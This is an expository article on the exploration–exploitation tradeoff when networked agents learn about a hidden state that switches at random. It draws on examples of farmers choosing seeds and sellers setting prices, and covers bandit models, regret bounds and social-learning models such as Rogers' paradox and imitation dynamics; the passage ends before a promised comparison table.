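# Exploration and exploitation when networked agents face a hidden state that switches over time

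## The choice, the changing state and the network

An agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) faces a choice between exploration and exploitation when it chooses repeatedly between actions and can learn how good they are only by trying them or watching others try them. Exploitation means choosing the action that currently looks best. Exploration, or experimenting, means choosing an action that currently looks worse in order to learn whether it has become better. In the version of this problem treated here, a hidden condition determines which action is best, and this condition changes at random over time. Many agents face the same condition at once and learn about it from one another through a network.

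### Two seeds and a shifting climate

*Crop variety management for climate adaptation supported by citizen science* (van Etten, de Sousa and colleagues, 2019) reports on 842 bean plots run by volunteer farmers in Nicaragua. Each farmer planted three varieties, assigned at random from a larger set, and ranked them. The rankings depended on night temperature. Where the maximum night temperature rose above 18.7 °C, three heat-tolerant varieties, including INTA Fuerte Sequía, did better than the seed farmers already grew. In cooler conditions the local seed was competitive. The national seed catalogue recommended two other varieties for the area, and both did worse than the local seed. It recommended INTA Fuerte Sequía only for warmer districts elsewhere, apparently because its advice was based on less heat stress than the farmers now had.

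In a simple version of this problem, a farmer plants one of two seeds each season, a local one or a heat-tolerant one. The local seed does better in cool spells and the heat-tolerant seed does better in warm ones. A real farmer can feel a hot night, but that does not tell her whether the seasons have become warm enough for the heat-tolerant seed to do better. The farmer in the model cannot observe temperature at all, and has only her own harvests and those she hears about to go by.

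Statisticians call such a problem a two-armed bandit, after a slot machine with two levers, or arms, where the gambler does not know which pays better. In *Bandit Problems*, Bergemann and Välimäki describe an agent who tries to make good decisions and improve her information at the same time. Her knowledge at any moment is her belief, the probability she gives to one value of the hidden state. She uses Bayes' rule to revise this probability when she gets new evidence.

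How she acts on that belief depends on how far ahead she looks. A myopic agent maximises only the current payoff. A forward-looking agent also counts the later payoffs that information brings, and may accept a worse harvest this year for better ones later. Myopia is a common modelling choice, partly because it keeps the mathematics tractable. For example, *Learning About a New Technology* (Conley and Udry, 2008) models Ghanaian pineapple farmers as maximising current expected profit.

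### How knowledge of the state decays

The simplest model of a shifting ranking is a two-state Markov chain, a random process that moves between two values with chances that depend only on its present value. If our farmer knows that the climate is cool now, knowing how long the cool spell has lasted doesn't help her predict the climate. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) puts such a state into a general network of agents and sets it up in a way that makes the arithmetic easy. A fair coin toss redraws the state at random moments, which arrive at a rate of λ per period, called the redraw rate.

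Half of all redraws leave the state unchanged, so the flip rate f, at which the state actually changes, is λ/2. With λ = 0.02, a redraw comes every 50 periods on average and a change every 100. Papers differ in which rate they use, so it is worth checking before comparing their numbers.

Suppose now that the farmer knows for certain that the local seed is better, and then hears nothing for t periods. Cut that stretch into n short slices. The chance of no redraw in one slice is about 1 − λt/n, and the chance of none in all n slices is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which tends to e^(−λt) as the slices shrink. If no redraw has come, the local seed is still better. If at least one has come, the latest was a fair coin toss and the chance is 1/2, however many came before it. Her belief that the local seed is still the better one is then

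b(t) = e^(−λt) × 1 + (1 − e^(−λt)) × 1/2 = 1/2 + (1/2)e^(−λt).

For λ = 0.02 and t = 50, the exponent is −1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the belief is about 0.68. In terms of the flip rate f, the same formula is 1/2 + (1/2)e^(−2ft).

The formula also gives the expected loss from an experiment. Suppose the better seed always yields one unit more than the worse. A farmer who plants the other seed is right with probability 1 − b instead of b, so she expects to lose 2b − 1 units, which equals e^(−λt).

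| Periods since last news (λ = 0.02) | Belief that the familiar seed is still better | Expected loss from one trial of the other seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

As the news gets older, the farmer's belief that the local seed is better falls towards 1/2 but never reaches it, so the expected loss from trying the other seed shrinks but never disappears. A myopic farmer, who considers only this season's harvest, therefore keeps planting the local seed forever unless news reaches her, even when she has almost no idea which seed is better.

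Acemoglu and colleagues obtain this formula for one especially symmetric kind of network (one exponent in their printed version uses calendar time where it should use the time since the last news). For networks in general they prove a weaker result that is enough here. Until news arrives, an agent's belief stays on the same side of 1/2, so a myopic agent changes her action only when news arrives. News here means a comparison between the two actions, which an agent gets when she sees a neighbour doing something different, when a more distant contact passes on word of it, or when she takes the other action herself by mistake. The model assumes that each such event reveals the ranking completely, which makes learning easier than it would be in a real field, where one harvest proves little. It also makes learning harder in one respect, by assuming that an agent's own payoff from the familiar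 action does not tell her that the ranking has changed. This is reasonable if both seeds have good and bad years together, but much less so if a change in the ranking shows up directly as a collapse in the familiar crop.

The result also depends on the coin being fair. Suppose that each redraw favours the local seed with probability only 0.3. The belief then falls towards 0.3, following 0.3 + 0.7e^(−λt), and with λ = 0.02 it drops below 1/2 after about 63 periods. At that point even a myopic farmer switches without any news, because the other seed now looks better. By the definitions above, this is exploitation, though it also brings information.

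When λ = 0, the state never changes, so whatever the farmer learns stays true. She can stop experimenting after one trial if it reveals the ranking, or, if trials are noisy, once she has run so many that another would be unlikely to change her choice. When λ is above zero, it never makes sense to stop for good. If she learned the ranking once and then planted the same seed for 1,000 periods at λ = 0.02, she would have the better seed only about 52.5% of the time, barely more often than if she chose by coin toss each season.

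A long memory cannot replace fresh trials either. Over many changes, each seed is the better one about half the time, so the two look alike when all past harvests are averaged. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026) finds this fault in standard bandit algorithms, whose estimates average over the hidden states. These algorithms keep accumulating regret, the payoff lost compared with always choosing the best action at that moment. The paper proposes summarising the recent history and, where possible, probing several actions afresh. Each probe gives up some payoff, and its result becomes outdated when the state changes. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) study the same problem for a seller who sets prices while demand shifts. For demand that changes in bursts, they construct a policy that repeatedly tests for a change.

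### Who sees what

A network consists of nodes, here the agents, and links between some pairs of them. Two linked agents are neighbours, and an agent's degree is her number of links. A path is a sequence of links that leads from one agent to another. *What are essential concepts about networks?* (2015) defines a connected component as a group in which a path joins every pair of members. News can in principle travel throughout a component, but not between components.

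Real networks of this kind can be thin, and even a village is a poor approximation to a group in which everyone observes everything. For *Social Learning Through Networks*, Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry surveyed about 450 people in four clusters of Ghanaian villages between 1996 and 1998, where farmers were switching from maize and cassava to pineapples for export. They matched each respondent at random with ten others from the same village. Only 11% of these pairs included a farmer who had ever received farming advice from the other. When matched with another farmer's pineapple plot, respondents could give some information about its inputs or harvest in about 7% of cases, and they could give a quantity in less than a third of those.

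It also matters whether a link reveals a neighbour's action, payoff or belief. In the example of the two seeds, suppose our farmer sees only that her neighbour has planted the local seed. If she assumes the neighbour is myopic, she learns that the neighbour's belief in that seed is above 1/2, but not how old the neighbour's news is. If the neighbour tells her the belief, and it is 0.68, she can work out from the formula that the news is 50 periods old. If she sees the harvest, she has evidence from this season, but only about the seed the neighbour planted.

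An agent can learn more from a neighbour's action when that action can vary finely. Conley and Udry give the example of three farmers in a line, where A and C each talk to B but not to each other. Every farmer's plot gives a reading of the best amount of fertiliser, which that farmer and any neighbour can see. Suppose the readings are 10 at A, 14 at B and 18 at C (the numbers are invented), and nobody has a prior opinion worth counting. B averages all three and applies 14. A knows two of the readings, sees B apply 14, and can solve for the third: 3 × 14 − 10 − 14 = 18. A has learned C's reading one period late, without ever speaking to C. The inference works only because A knows whom B talks to and how B reasons, and it grows harder with every farmer added to the line. There is nothing to explore in this example, since any amount of fertiliser gives an equally good reading. If B were choosing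 between two seeds instead, the choice could take only two values, and A would learn far less from it.

In the experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), subjects could see all of one another's private evidence, yet they did better when they could also see what others had chosen. A perfect reasoner with the same evidence would have gained nothing from seeing those choices. They probably helped the subjects because a choice sums up evidence that others have already combined. Learning from others also carries a risk of double counting, in which people treat several neighbours' opinions as independent when they all come from one source. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) review this problem at length in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*.

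Information about payoffs does seem to pass along real social links and change what people do. Conley and Udry found that pineapple farmers moved towards the fertiliser levels that had done surprisingly well for the farmers they talked to, and that newcomers to the crop responded most. Using the same method, they found no such effect for maize and cassava, which everyone already knew how to grow. This makes it less likely that shared weather or soil explains the result. But they also cite an experiment in western Kenya in which information from neighbours or from a farmer's own experience mattered very little for fertiliser use.

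### Information as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. The result of a trial fully meets the first condition, since the farmer who tried the seed knows no less after her neighbour looks over the fence. It meets the second only as far as the links reach, so on a network it is a local public good. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, concluded that trial results are a public good in bandit problems where many players learn from one another's trials.

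Suppose one trial would reveal the ranking to the farmer in the earlier example whose news is 50 periods old. The trial would lower her immediate expected payoff by 0.37 units. The fresh news would raise her chance of planting the better seed in the next period from 0.68 to 0.99, a gain of 0.31 units, and would add another 0.30 in the period after that. A myopic farmer would consider only the immediate loss and skip the trial, but a forward-looking one who gave those two later periods full weight would go ahead, because their combined gain of 0.61 exceeds the loss. If nine neighbours with equally old news also saw the result, the ten of them together would gain about 3.1 units in the first period after the trial. A planner, an imagined decision-maker who sets everyone's actions to maximise total payoff, would therefore order the trial much sooner than any of the ten would choose it for herself.

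Each of the ten would rather one of the others experimented, since she would then get the 0.61 without giving up the 0.37. Experimenting less because you can also learn from others' experiments is called free-riding. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) found behaviour consistent with it among experimental subjects.

Making every result public does not remove the difficulty. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case with a fixed state in which people choose one after another, each only once, and everyone sees all earlier payoffs. Action a yields either 1 or −1, and action b yields either 2 or −2. Suppose that a is known to yield 1, and that b is equally likely to be good or bad. Whoever tries b first gives up a sure 1 for an expected payoff of 0. Each later person would gain 1 if b proved good, or 1/2 on average, so the trial would benefit the group on average if more than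 two people were still to come. But the person who tries b has no later turn in which to use the result, so everyone can keep choosing a.

The organisers of the Nicaraguan trials avoided part of this problem by assigning the seeds at random, so that farmers who had volunteered could not leave the doubtful varieties to others. Most groups have no such organiser, and when the state keeps changing, someone has to keep repeating the trial. The questions are then who should experiment, how much they should experiment given how fast the state changes and what a trial costs, and how the links between agents, which spread the benefit of each trial, change the incentive to make one.

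## One agent keeping track of a state that switches

An agent with no neighbours cannot wait to learn from others' trials. She bears the full loss from every experiment and keeps the full benefit, so her behaviour is the benchmark for measuring free-riding in a group. Her problem is hard even without neighbours, because the method that solves it for a fixed state fails once the state can change.

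### Options that change while idle

Bandit problems have a simple solution when each option changes only when the agent uses it. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, traces this solution to Gittins and Jones. They showed that the agent can give each option a number, the Gittins index, which depends only on that option's own rewards and on how use changes it. If she discounts future payoffs by a constant factor, she does best by always choosing the option with the highest index. She therefore doesn't have to consider all the options jointly, a task that grows exponentially with their number.

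The rule works only if options lose no value while they go unused. Suppose that option A yields 10 today but spoils overnight, and that option B yields 11 the first time the agent uses it, today or tomorrow. If the index leaves out the spoilage, it ranks B first, since 11 is more than 10. But using B first yields 11 in total, while using A first yields 21. The agent has to consider what happens to each option while she uses the other.

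Peter Whittle introduced restless bandits in 1988 to model projects that can change even while idle. An agent has many projects and must work on a fixed number of them, M, in each period. Whittle relaxed this to a requirement that she work on M projects on average, which lets her treat each project separately if she receives a subsidy for every period in which she leaves it idle. The Whittle index of a project in a given state is the subsidy that would make her indifferent between working on it and leaving it idle. The index makes sense only if raising the subsidy never leads her to work on a project that she would have left idle at a lower subsidy. If idle projects do not change, the index reduces to the Gittins index.

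Working on the M projects with the highest Whittle indices is a good rule of thumb but not always optimal. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the exact problem is PSPACE-hard, even when the projects change in a perfectly predictable way, and they regard this as much stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness. *On an index policy for restless bandits* (Weber and Weiss, 1990) showed that as the number of projects grows and the active share stays the same, the best achievable reward per project approaches that of the relaxed problem.

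The seed that a farmer leaves in the shed is restless, because the climate keeps changing whether or not she plants it. But her problem differs from Whittle's, in which projects change independently of one another, because a single climate determines how well both seeds grow. Economists have studied this case of one shared hidden state, with a seller instead of a farmer.

### Rare changes still cause mistakes

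In *Learning about Variable Demand in the Long Run*, Rustichini and Wolinsky (1995) studied a monopolist, a seller without competitors, who learns about demand from what she sells at the prices she sets. They let demand follow a Markov process and compared her with a seller who always knows the current demand. They found that even when the rate of change is negligible, so that each discovery stays useful for a very long time, the uninformed seller departs from the informed seller's policy for a non-negligible share of the time, as long as she discounts the future at all.

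A rough calculation for the farmer with two seeds shows how this can happen. Suppose she values each season's harvest at 0.9 of the previous season's, one trial reveals the ranking, and changes are so rare that she can treat the ranking as permanent. If she believes with probability b that the familiar seed is better, trying the other seed lowers her expected harvest this season by 2b − 1 units. With probability 1 − b, she discovers that the other seed is better and gains one unit in every later season, worth 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9 units today. The trial is worthwhile once 9(1 − b) is at least 2b − 1, which happens when b falls to 10/11, or about 0.91.

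Her belief takes about 0.2/λ periods to fall that far, which is 100 periods at λ = 0.002 and 10,000 at λ = 0.00002. When changes are rarer, her wait grows in proportion to the spells of weather, so she plants the wrong seed about 5% of the time in both cases. If she discounts by 0.99 instead of 0.9, the share falls to about 0.5%. If she does not discount at all, the best wait grows only with the square root of the time between changes, so the share falls toward zero as changes become rare.

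### Two demand curves and an uninformative price

The farmer's trials are all or nothing, but a seller can experiment by degrees, moving her price a little or a lot away from the one that looks most profitable. Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, studied a monopolist who does this in continuous time while demand switches at random. They found two very different regimes. In one, she experiments to an extreme degree and tracks demand well. In the other, she experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly and eventually gets stuck using only some of the actions open to her.

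An example with straight demand curves and invented numbers shows the mechanism. At price p, the seller expects to sell 12 − 2p units per period in state A and 6 − p/2 in state B. Production is free. If she knew the state, she would charge 3 in A and 6 in B, and earn 18 per period either way. The two curves cross at a price of 4, where she expects to sell 4 units in both states, so she learns nothing about the state from sales at that price. At any other price, expected sales in the two states differ by 1.5 times the distance from 4.

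Let x be her belief that the state is B, let a fair coin redraw the state at rate λ, and let σ measure the random noise in sales. Over a short time dt her belief changes by

dx = λ(1/2 − x) dt + x(1 − x) × [1.5(p − 4)/σ] × dW,

where dW is the surprise in sales, scaled to have the same spread at every price. The first term is the familiar decay of old news towards 1/2. The second term is the effect of fresh news, and it disappears at a price of 4.

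A myopic seller charges (6 − 3x)/(2 − 1.5x), which rises from 3 when she is sure of A to 6 when she is sure of B. It equals 4 when x is 2/3. Suppose she starts out fairly sure of A and demand then switches to B. Her belief in B rises and so does her price, but her sales become less informative as the price approaches 4. At x = 2/3 sales would carry no information, while the first term would still push her belief back towards 1/2. Her belief therefore never gets past 2/3 and she never charges more than 4, although a price of 6 would be best half the time. If she starts out sure of B instead, her belief eventually falls below 2/3 and stays there.

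A forward-looking seller takes into account that information arrives at a rate proportional to (p − 4)². Let k be its value per unit of (p − 4)². Formally, k = ½x²(1 − x)²(1.5/σ)²V″(x), where V(x) is her expected discounted profit from belief x onwards and V″ is its curvature. If m is the myopic price, charging p instead loses her s(p − m)² in current profit, with s = 2 − 1.5x. She therefore chooses the price that maximises

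k(p − 4)² − s(p − m)².

When k is smaller than s, the best price is s/(s − k) times as far from 4 as the myopic price is. At x = 1/2, the myopic price is 3.6 and s is 1.25. If k is 0.625, she doubles the distance and charges 3.2, which quadruples the flow of information and lowers her expected profit from 16.2 to 16.0 per period. But at x = 2/3 the myopic price is 4, so the best price is also 4, and moderate experimentation leaves the trap in place.

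When k is larger than s, each step away from 4 gains her more from information than it costs her in profit, so she sets a price at one end of the possible range. She then jumps over the uninformative price instead of settling on it, and her belief can follow demand in both directions.

This also explains why her policy can change abruptly. At x = 2/3 the expression above becomes (k − s)(p − 4)², so the best price is exactly 4 if k is slightly below s, and as far from 4 as possible if k is slightly above it. Information is less valuable to her if she discounts the future more, or if demand switches faster and makes the information go out of date sooner. A small change in either rate can therefore move her from one regime to the other, and Keller and Rady prove that the optimal policy is discontinuous in both. There is probably feedback too, because a seller who has escaped the trap can act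 on evidence for state B that a trapped seller would never use.

### Regret when payoffs keep moving

These sellers know the demand curves and the switching rates but not the current state. Learning theorists usually assume that the agent knows much less, and work out how much regret she cannot avoid. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, assume only that average payoffs move by at most V in total over T periods, counting the largest change in any option's average each period. They show that with K options, no policy can guarantee regret of a lower order than (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and they construct one that achieves this order up to a factor logarithmic in K. For a fixed state, the corresponding order is √T. Over a million periods, ignoring constants and the effect of K and V, regret is 10,000 units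 when average payoffs can change and 1,000 when the state is fixed.

The proof of the lower limit uses a worst-case sequence of payoffs. It divides the T periods into blocks of length D, and in each block one option, drawn afresh at random, yields ε more than the others. Detecting a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² trials, so if ε is about 1/√D, the block ends before the agent can be confident which option is best. Over all the blocks she loses about T/√D. Shorter blocks would increase her loss, but each new block uses up about ε of the permitted movement. The T/D blocks together use about T/D^(3/2), which must not exceed V, so D must be at least about (T/V)^(2/3). Substituting this value into T/√D gives a loss of about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

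A long memory averages out more noise but includes more outdated observations. For demand that changes smoothly, Keskin and Zeevi manage this tradeoff by giving older observations less weight. But no weighting can remove the regret from a Markov-switching state, because such a state changes payoffs by a fixed amount at a steady rate. The total change in payoffs, V, therefore grows in proportion to the time horizon, T, and so does the regret.

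Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Regime Switching Bandits*, therefore compare the agent with a less demanding standard, an ideal player who knows the switching probabilities and the payoff distributions but, like her, cannot see the state. The agent has to estimate both from her own payoffs. Their algorithm alternates between phases in which it picks options at random to estimate the model and longer phases in which it acts on its belief about the state. Its regret relative to the ideal player over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. A rough calculation gives the same exponent. Using n rounds for random trials loses about n in payoff and leaves estimation errors of about 1/√n, which reduce the payoff by about T/√n over the whole run. The two losses are equal when n = T^(2/3). The average extra loss per round from not knowing the model shrinks to zero as T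 grows, while the loss from not seeing the state remains. The result assumes that the algorithm can compute the best policy for any given model, which is intractable in general.

Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, put a limit on the remaining loss of an agent who knows how the state tends to move. The limit uses the entropy rate of the best action, H, which measures how uncertain the best action in the next period would be to someone who knew the best action in every earlier period. If there are two actions and the best one switches with probability f each period, H = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f). This is about 0.056 for f = 0.01, compared with 0.69 if a fair coin toss decided the best action each period.

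The information ratio Γ is the highest value, over all periods, of the squared expected regret divided by the information gained about the best action. Expected regret in any period is therefore at most the square root of the product of Γ and that period's information gain. The gains over T periods add up to at most the total uncertainty about the sequence of best actions, which is TH. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, average expected regret per period is then at most √(ΓH).

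For Thompson sampling, a common algorithm that chooses each action with the probability that it is currently best, Γ is at most 2σ² times the number of actions. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, and average regret is at most 0.24 for f = 0.01 and 0.03 for f = 0.0001. Min and Russo construct problems in which no algorithm can beat this kind of limit by more than logarithmic factors.

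Only changes in the options' ranking count towards H. In one of their simulated examples, the values of both options rise and fall together quickly, but the difference between them changes slowly, and the best option changes only five times in 1,000 periods. The speed of the shared movement barely affected the algorithms' performance. Likewise, if a farmer's two seeds have good and bad years together, choosing between them is easier than her changing harvests would suggest.

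### How often to check

An agent would never need to experiment if every action revealed the payoffs of all the others. Min and Russo show that in this case always choosing the action that currently looks best does at least as well as Thompson sampling. An agent who can pay for information without changing what she does, for example by commissioning a soil test, falls between this case and the farmer's. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) studies when such an agent should pay and how much she should find out. Each purchase has a fixed cost and a further cost that rises with the certainty it adds. In the long run she either stops buying information or buys it at regular intervals, with each purchase returning her to one of two levels of confidence.

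As the state becomes more volatile, the agent may check it more or less often. A simplified case shows both effects. Suppose that a test costs 5 units and fully reveals the state, the right action earns one unit more per period than the wrong one, and the agent maximises her average payoff without discounting.

| Redraw rate λ | Average periods between changes | Best gap between tests | Belief just before a test |
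|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 149 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 53 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 34 | 0.59 |
| 0.09 | 22 | 43 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 20 | never tests | – |

As volatility rises from near zero, she has more to find out, so at first she tests more often. But each result also goes out of date sooner. Compared with guessing, a single result is worth 1/(2λ) units in total. At λ = 0.1 that equals the 5 units a test costs, so she stops testing. For problems that treat the two states alike, Barilla proves that this pattern holds when volatility is very low and when it is very high. There is no general rule for the range in between, and in some examples the frequency of testing rises and falls repeatedly as volatility increases. Keller and Rady (1999), in *Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly*, found something similar for two competing firms, which are most likely to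 experiment when their market changes moderately often.

More time to learn can even leave an agent worse off. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (2026) considers an agent who observes a Markov state through her own actions and then makes one final decision. If the state starts from its long-run distribution, extra observations never hurt her. If she starts out knowing more than the long-run distribution, her knowledge may go out of date faster than new observations can replace it. For example, a farmer who knows today's climate and can choose seed only once would rather choose now than after 50 periods of weak evidence.

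Barilla also finds a trap, but its cause differs from that of the seller's. At some information costs, an agent who starts very unsure never buys any information, while an otherwise identical agent who starts well informed keeps renewing her knowledge for ever. This happens because building up knowledge from ignorance costs more than it is worth, even though renewing recent knowledge is worthwhile.

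Whether an agent should give up experimenting for good depends on the fixed cost of a trial. The farmer pays none, and her expected loss from a trial shrinks towards zero as her news gets older. If she is forward-looking and one trial reveals the ranking, a trial will therefore eventually become worthwhile, however volatile the climate. If she also had to buy new equipment for each trial, she could, like Barilla's agent, do best never to experiment when the climate is volatile enough.

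## Copying and experimenting in large populations

A farmer who lives among many others can copy what they plant instead of experimenting. In the simplest model, people mix at random rather than in a fixed network, so each is equally likely to observe any other. Copying then often leaves the average farmer no better off than if everyone learned alone, because people collect less information once they can get it from others.

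### Why copiers and learners earn the same

The anthropologist Alan Rogers made this point in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988) with a model of an imaginary species, which works equally well for farmers. In each generation, some farmers are individual learners, who pay a cost c to find out which of two seeds is currently better. The others are copiers, who plant whatever a random member of the previous generation planted. With probability u, a fair coin flip redraws the climate each generation, so u is the redraw rate per generation. Rogers measures payoffs relative to a random choice, so we can count the right seed as +1 and the wrong one as −1. An individual learner always has the right seed and earns 1 − c, whatever the others do.

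A copier's payoff depends on the age of her information. The farmer she copies may also have copied someone, and so on back to a farmer who tested the climate τ generations ago. If a share p of each generation copies, the chain has this length with probability p^(τ−1) × (1 − p). With probability (1 − u)^τ there has been no redraw since the test, and the seed is still worth +1. Otherwise it is worth 0 on average. Summing over all possible lengths gives

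copier's payoff = (1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)].

This falls from 1 − u when almost nobody copies to 0 when everybody does.

With u = 0.1 and c = 0.5, everyone earns 0.5 if everyone learns individually. The first copier earns 0.9, because she gets the last generation's correct answer without paying for a test. As copying spreads, copiers pick up older information and their payoff falls. Copying and testing pay equally when one farmer in nine still tests the climate. Copiers then earn 0.5, the same as everyone earned before copying began. Only 78% of farmers now plant the right seed, and the population's savings on tests exactly offset its lost harvests.

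The argument hardly depends on these numbers. Individual learners earn 1 − c regardless of what others do. In equilibrium copiers must earn the same, or farmers would keep switching between the two ways of learning, so the average is also 1 − c. It does not rise even if copying becomes cheaper or easier, because more farmers then copy, and their information gets older until the gain is cancelled.

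A planner who could set the share of farmers who test would choose about 39% in this example, raising the average payoff to 0.67. The equilibrium share is only 11% because farmers deciding whether to test ignore the benefit to those who later copy them. This is free-riding across a whole population, although the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes the evidence that people explore less in groups as mixed.

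Rogers also asked how closely behaviour can follow the environment when most people copy. If 90% of people copy, a correlation of 0.9 between behaviour and environment is possible only if the environment changes no more than once every 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

### Copying only when it works

Rogers listed several features of real learning that the model leaves out. For example, people may copy the successful more than others, or may choose how to learn based on how good their information is. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson explored the second possibility in 1995. According to the summary of this work in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009), average payoffs can rise above those of individual learners if each individual switches between copying and learning for herself.

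Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a simple rule of this kind. A critical learner copies first, and learns for herself only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Suppose that there are many seeds, that the best one changes with probability 0.05 per generation, and that a farmer can tell without any loss of payoff whether a copied seed suits the present climate. If everyone follows the rule, everyone ends up with the best seed. A copied seed is therefore still right 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, the farmer finds the new best seed herself, which lowers her payoff by 0.5. Her average payoff is 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. In the same population a pure copier would average 0.9 and a pure individual learner 0.5, so neither could spread.

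Rogers' result does not hold for this rule because a critical learner needs fewer tests when the people around her are well informed. Their knowledge therefore raises the average payoff instead of merely attracting more copiers. Enquist and colleagues find that critical learning always does better than pure copying and typically better than pure individual learning. Other strategies can invade it if people copy very inaccurately, if the environment is highly variable, or if copying takes much more effort than individual learning.

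The effect of copying also depends on whether individuals mix randomly. Rendell and colleagues simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, and in some runs individuals could copy only their neighbours and leave offspring only next to themselves. In these runs, pure copying could spread even while it lowered the average payoff below that of individual learners, though under other conditions it raised the average. Critical learning usually solved the problem, but pure copiers sometimes drove it out.

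All of this assumes that a farmer can recognise a bad choice once she has copied it. Rendell and colleagues explicitly assume that individuals can tell when a behaviour does not fit the environment without knowing what the environment is. If both kinds of seed do well or badly in the same years, a farmer cannot tell from her own harvest whether she chose the worse one. She can only compare her harvest with that of someone who planted the other seed.

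### When everyone imitates

In *Imitation and Experimentation in Changing Contests*, Squintani and Välimäki (2001) study a population whose members learn only from matches against one another. The paper first circulated in 1999 as *Imitation and Experimentation in a Changing Environment*. The population is a continuum, so large that chance differences between individuals average out. Each player meets random opponents at rate μ, and both players in a match choose one of two actions. If they choose differently, the player with the currently better action wins one unit from the other, and both learn which action is better. If they choose the same action, they draw and learn nothing.

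A player's payoff in a match is her own score minus her opponent's, where the better action scores 1 and the worse scores 0. She cannot influence her opponent's choice, so subtracting the opponent's score does not affect her incentives. The players are like farmers who harvest one unit more from the better seed and compare harvests whenever they meet.

The better action changes at flip rate f, which Squintani and Välimäki call λ. Let f = 1, so an average spell between changes lasts one unit of time and contains μ matches for each player. As before, a myopic player repeats her action until she loses a match, and then adopts the winner's action.

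Let x be the share of players who use action 1. While action 1 is better, a player of action 2 switches when she meets a player of action 1, so

dx/dt = μx(1 − x).

The log-odds, ln[x/(1 − x)], change at a rate of (dx/dt)/[x(1 − x)]. This rate is constant at μ while action 1 is better and at −μ while action 2 is better.

Suppose μ = 100 and the population starts evenly divided. Action 1 is better for one unit of time, and the log-odds climb to 100. Action 2 is then better for 0.8 units, and the log-odds fall to 20. All but two players in a billion still use action 1, although it has been the worse action for 80 matches. If action 1 now becomes better again, the log-odds start to climb from 20, and almost no one will have used action 2 while it was better.

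Spells of the two kinds are equally long on average, so the log-odds follow a symmetric random walk, with very large steps and no pull back towards zero. A share between 1% and 99% corresponds to log-odds between about −4.6 and 4.6, and the walk spends almost no time in such a narrow range. Squintani and Välimäki prove that in the long run half of all spells go undetected, meaning practically nobody uses the better action at any time during the spell. In almost all the others, the population was already using the better action when the spell began. Over the long run, the population does no better than if it had picked one action at random and never switched.

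Meeting more often does not help, because the result holds for every meeting rate μ. More frequent meetings spread the better action faster after the state changes, but they also leave fewer people using that action beforehand. If one state is more common than the other, imitation leads the population to settle on the action suited to the more common state. For example, if the climate is warm 60% of the time, almost everyone eventually plants the heat-tolerant seed every season, which is the wrong choice 40% of the time.

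A real population would do even worse. At log-odds of 100, about one player in 10⁴³ uses the other action. In any finite population that minority would have died out, so every match would be a draw and imitation could never bring the action back.

### How much experimentation survives

Squintani and Välimäki then let players count all their future payoffs, without discounting. To keep the problem manageable, they assume each player remembers only her last match. If someone won it, she plays the winning action, because the state has probably not changed in the short time since then. If it was a draw, she tries the other action with a small probability ε. They ask which value of ε can last when each player chooses what is best for herself.

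The rate of experimentation cannot be zero in equilibrium. If nobody else experimented, the whole population would use the wrong action about half of the time. A player who tried the other action after a draw would have an even chance of losing one unit and then going back, and an even chance of winning that match and nearly every later one until the next change. Those wins would total about 100 units if μ = 100, so she should experiment.

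ε cannot be high either. Suppose the others experimented after one draw in ten. When the state changed, about 10% of players would already be using the better action, and most of the rest would join them within about two matches. A player who had just drawn could therefore be almost certain that her action was right. Even if it was wrong, an experiment would gain her only a match or two before the others caught up, so she would do better not to experiment. Since the incentive to experiment changes continuously with ε, each player is indifferent between experimenting and not at some intermediate rate.

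Its approximate size follows from two conditions. Let T be the time the majority takes to switch after a change. An average spell lasts one unit of time, so T is also roughly the share of time during which the majority is wrong. An experiment at a random moment in this period wins, on average, half of the μT matches that the period contains. At any other time it loses one unit. A player is indifferent if the expected gain, T × μT/2, equals the expected loss of about 1:

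μT²/2 = 1, so μT = √(2μ).

The other condition is that the experiments must be frequent enough for the majority to switch in exactly this time. Just before a change, a share ε of players is trying the action that is about to become better. After the change, new experimenters keep joining them, which has the same effect as doubling the initial share to 2ε. The log-odds then rise from about ln(2ε) to 0 at speed μ, so μT = ln[1/(2ε)]. Combining this with the first condition gives

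ε ≈ (1/2)e^(−√(2μ)),

which is the limit that Squintani and Välimäki obtain for large μ. For a flip rate other than 1, μ becomes μ/f.

If the hidden state lasts an average of μ = 100 matches, the majority takes about √(2μ) ≈ 14 matches to switch after a change. Players experiment after fewer than one draw in two million. Such rare experiments are enough because the number of winners grows exponentially. Cutting the experimentation rate ε a hundredfold delays the switch by fewer than five matches.

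A planner who could set ε for everyone would choose a much higher rate. After each change, the population loses about ln[1/(2ε)]/μ in time spent on the wrong action. At other times, a share ε of players takes the wrong action while experimenting. The sum of these losses is smallest when ε = 1/μ, or one draw in 100 if μ = 100. The table below compares the two outcomes using the same approximations.

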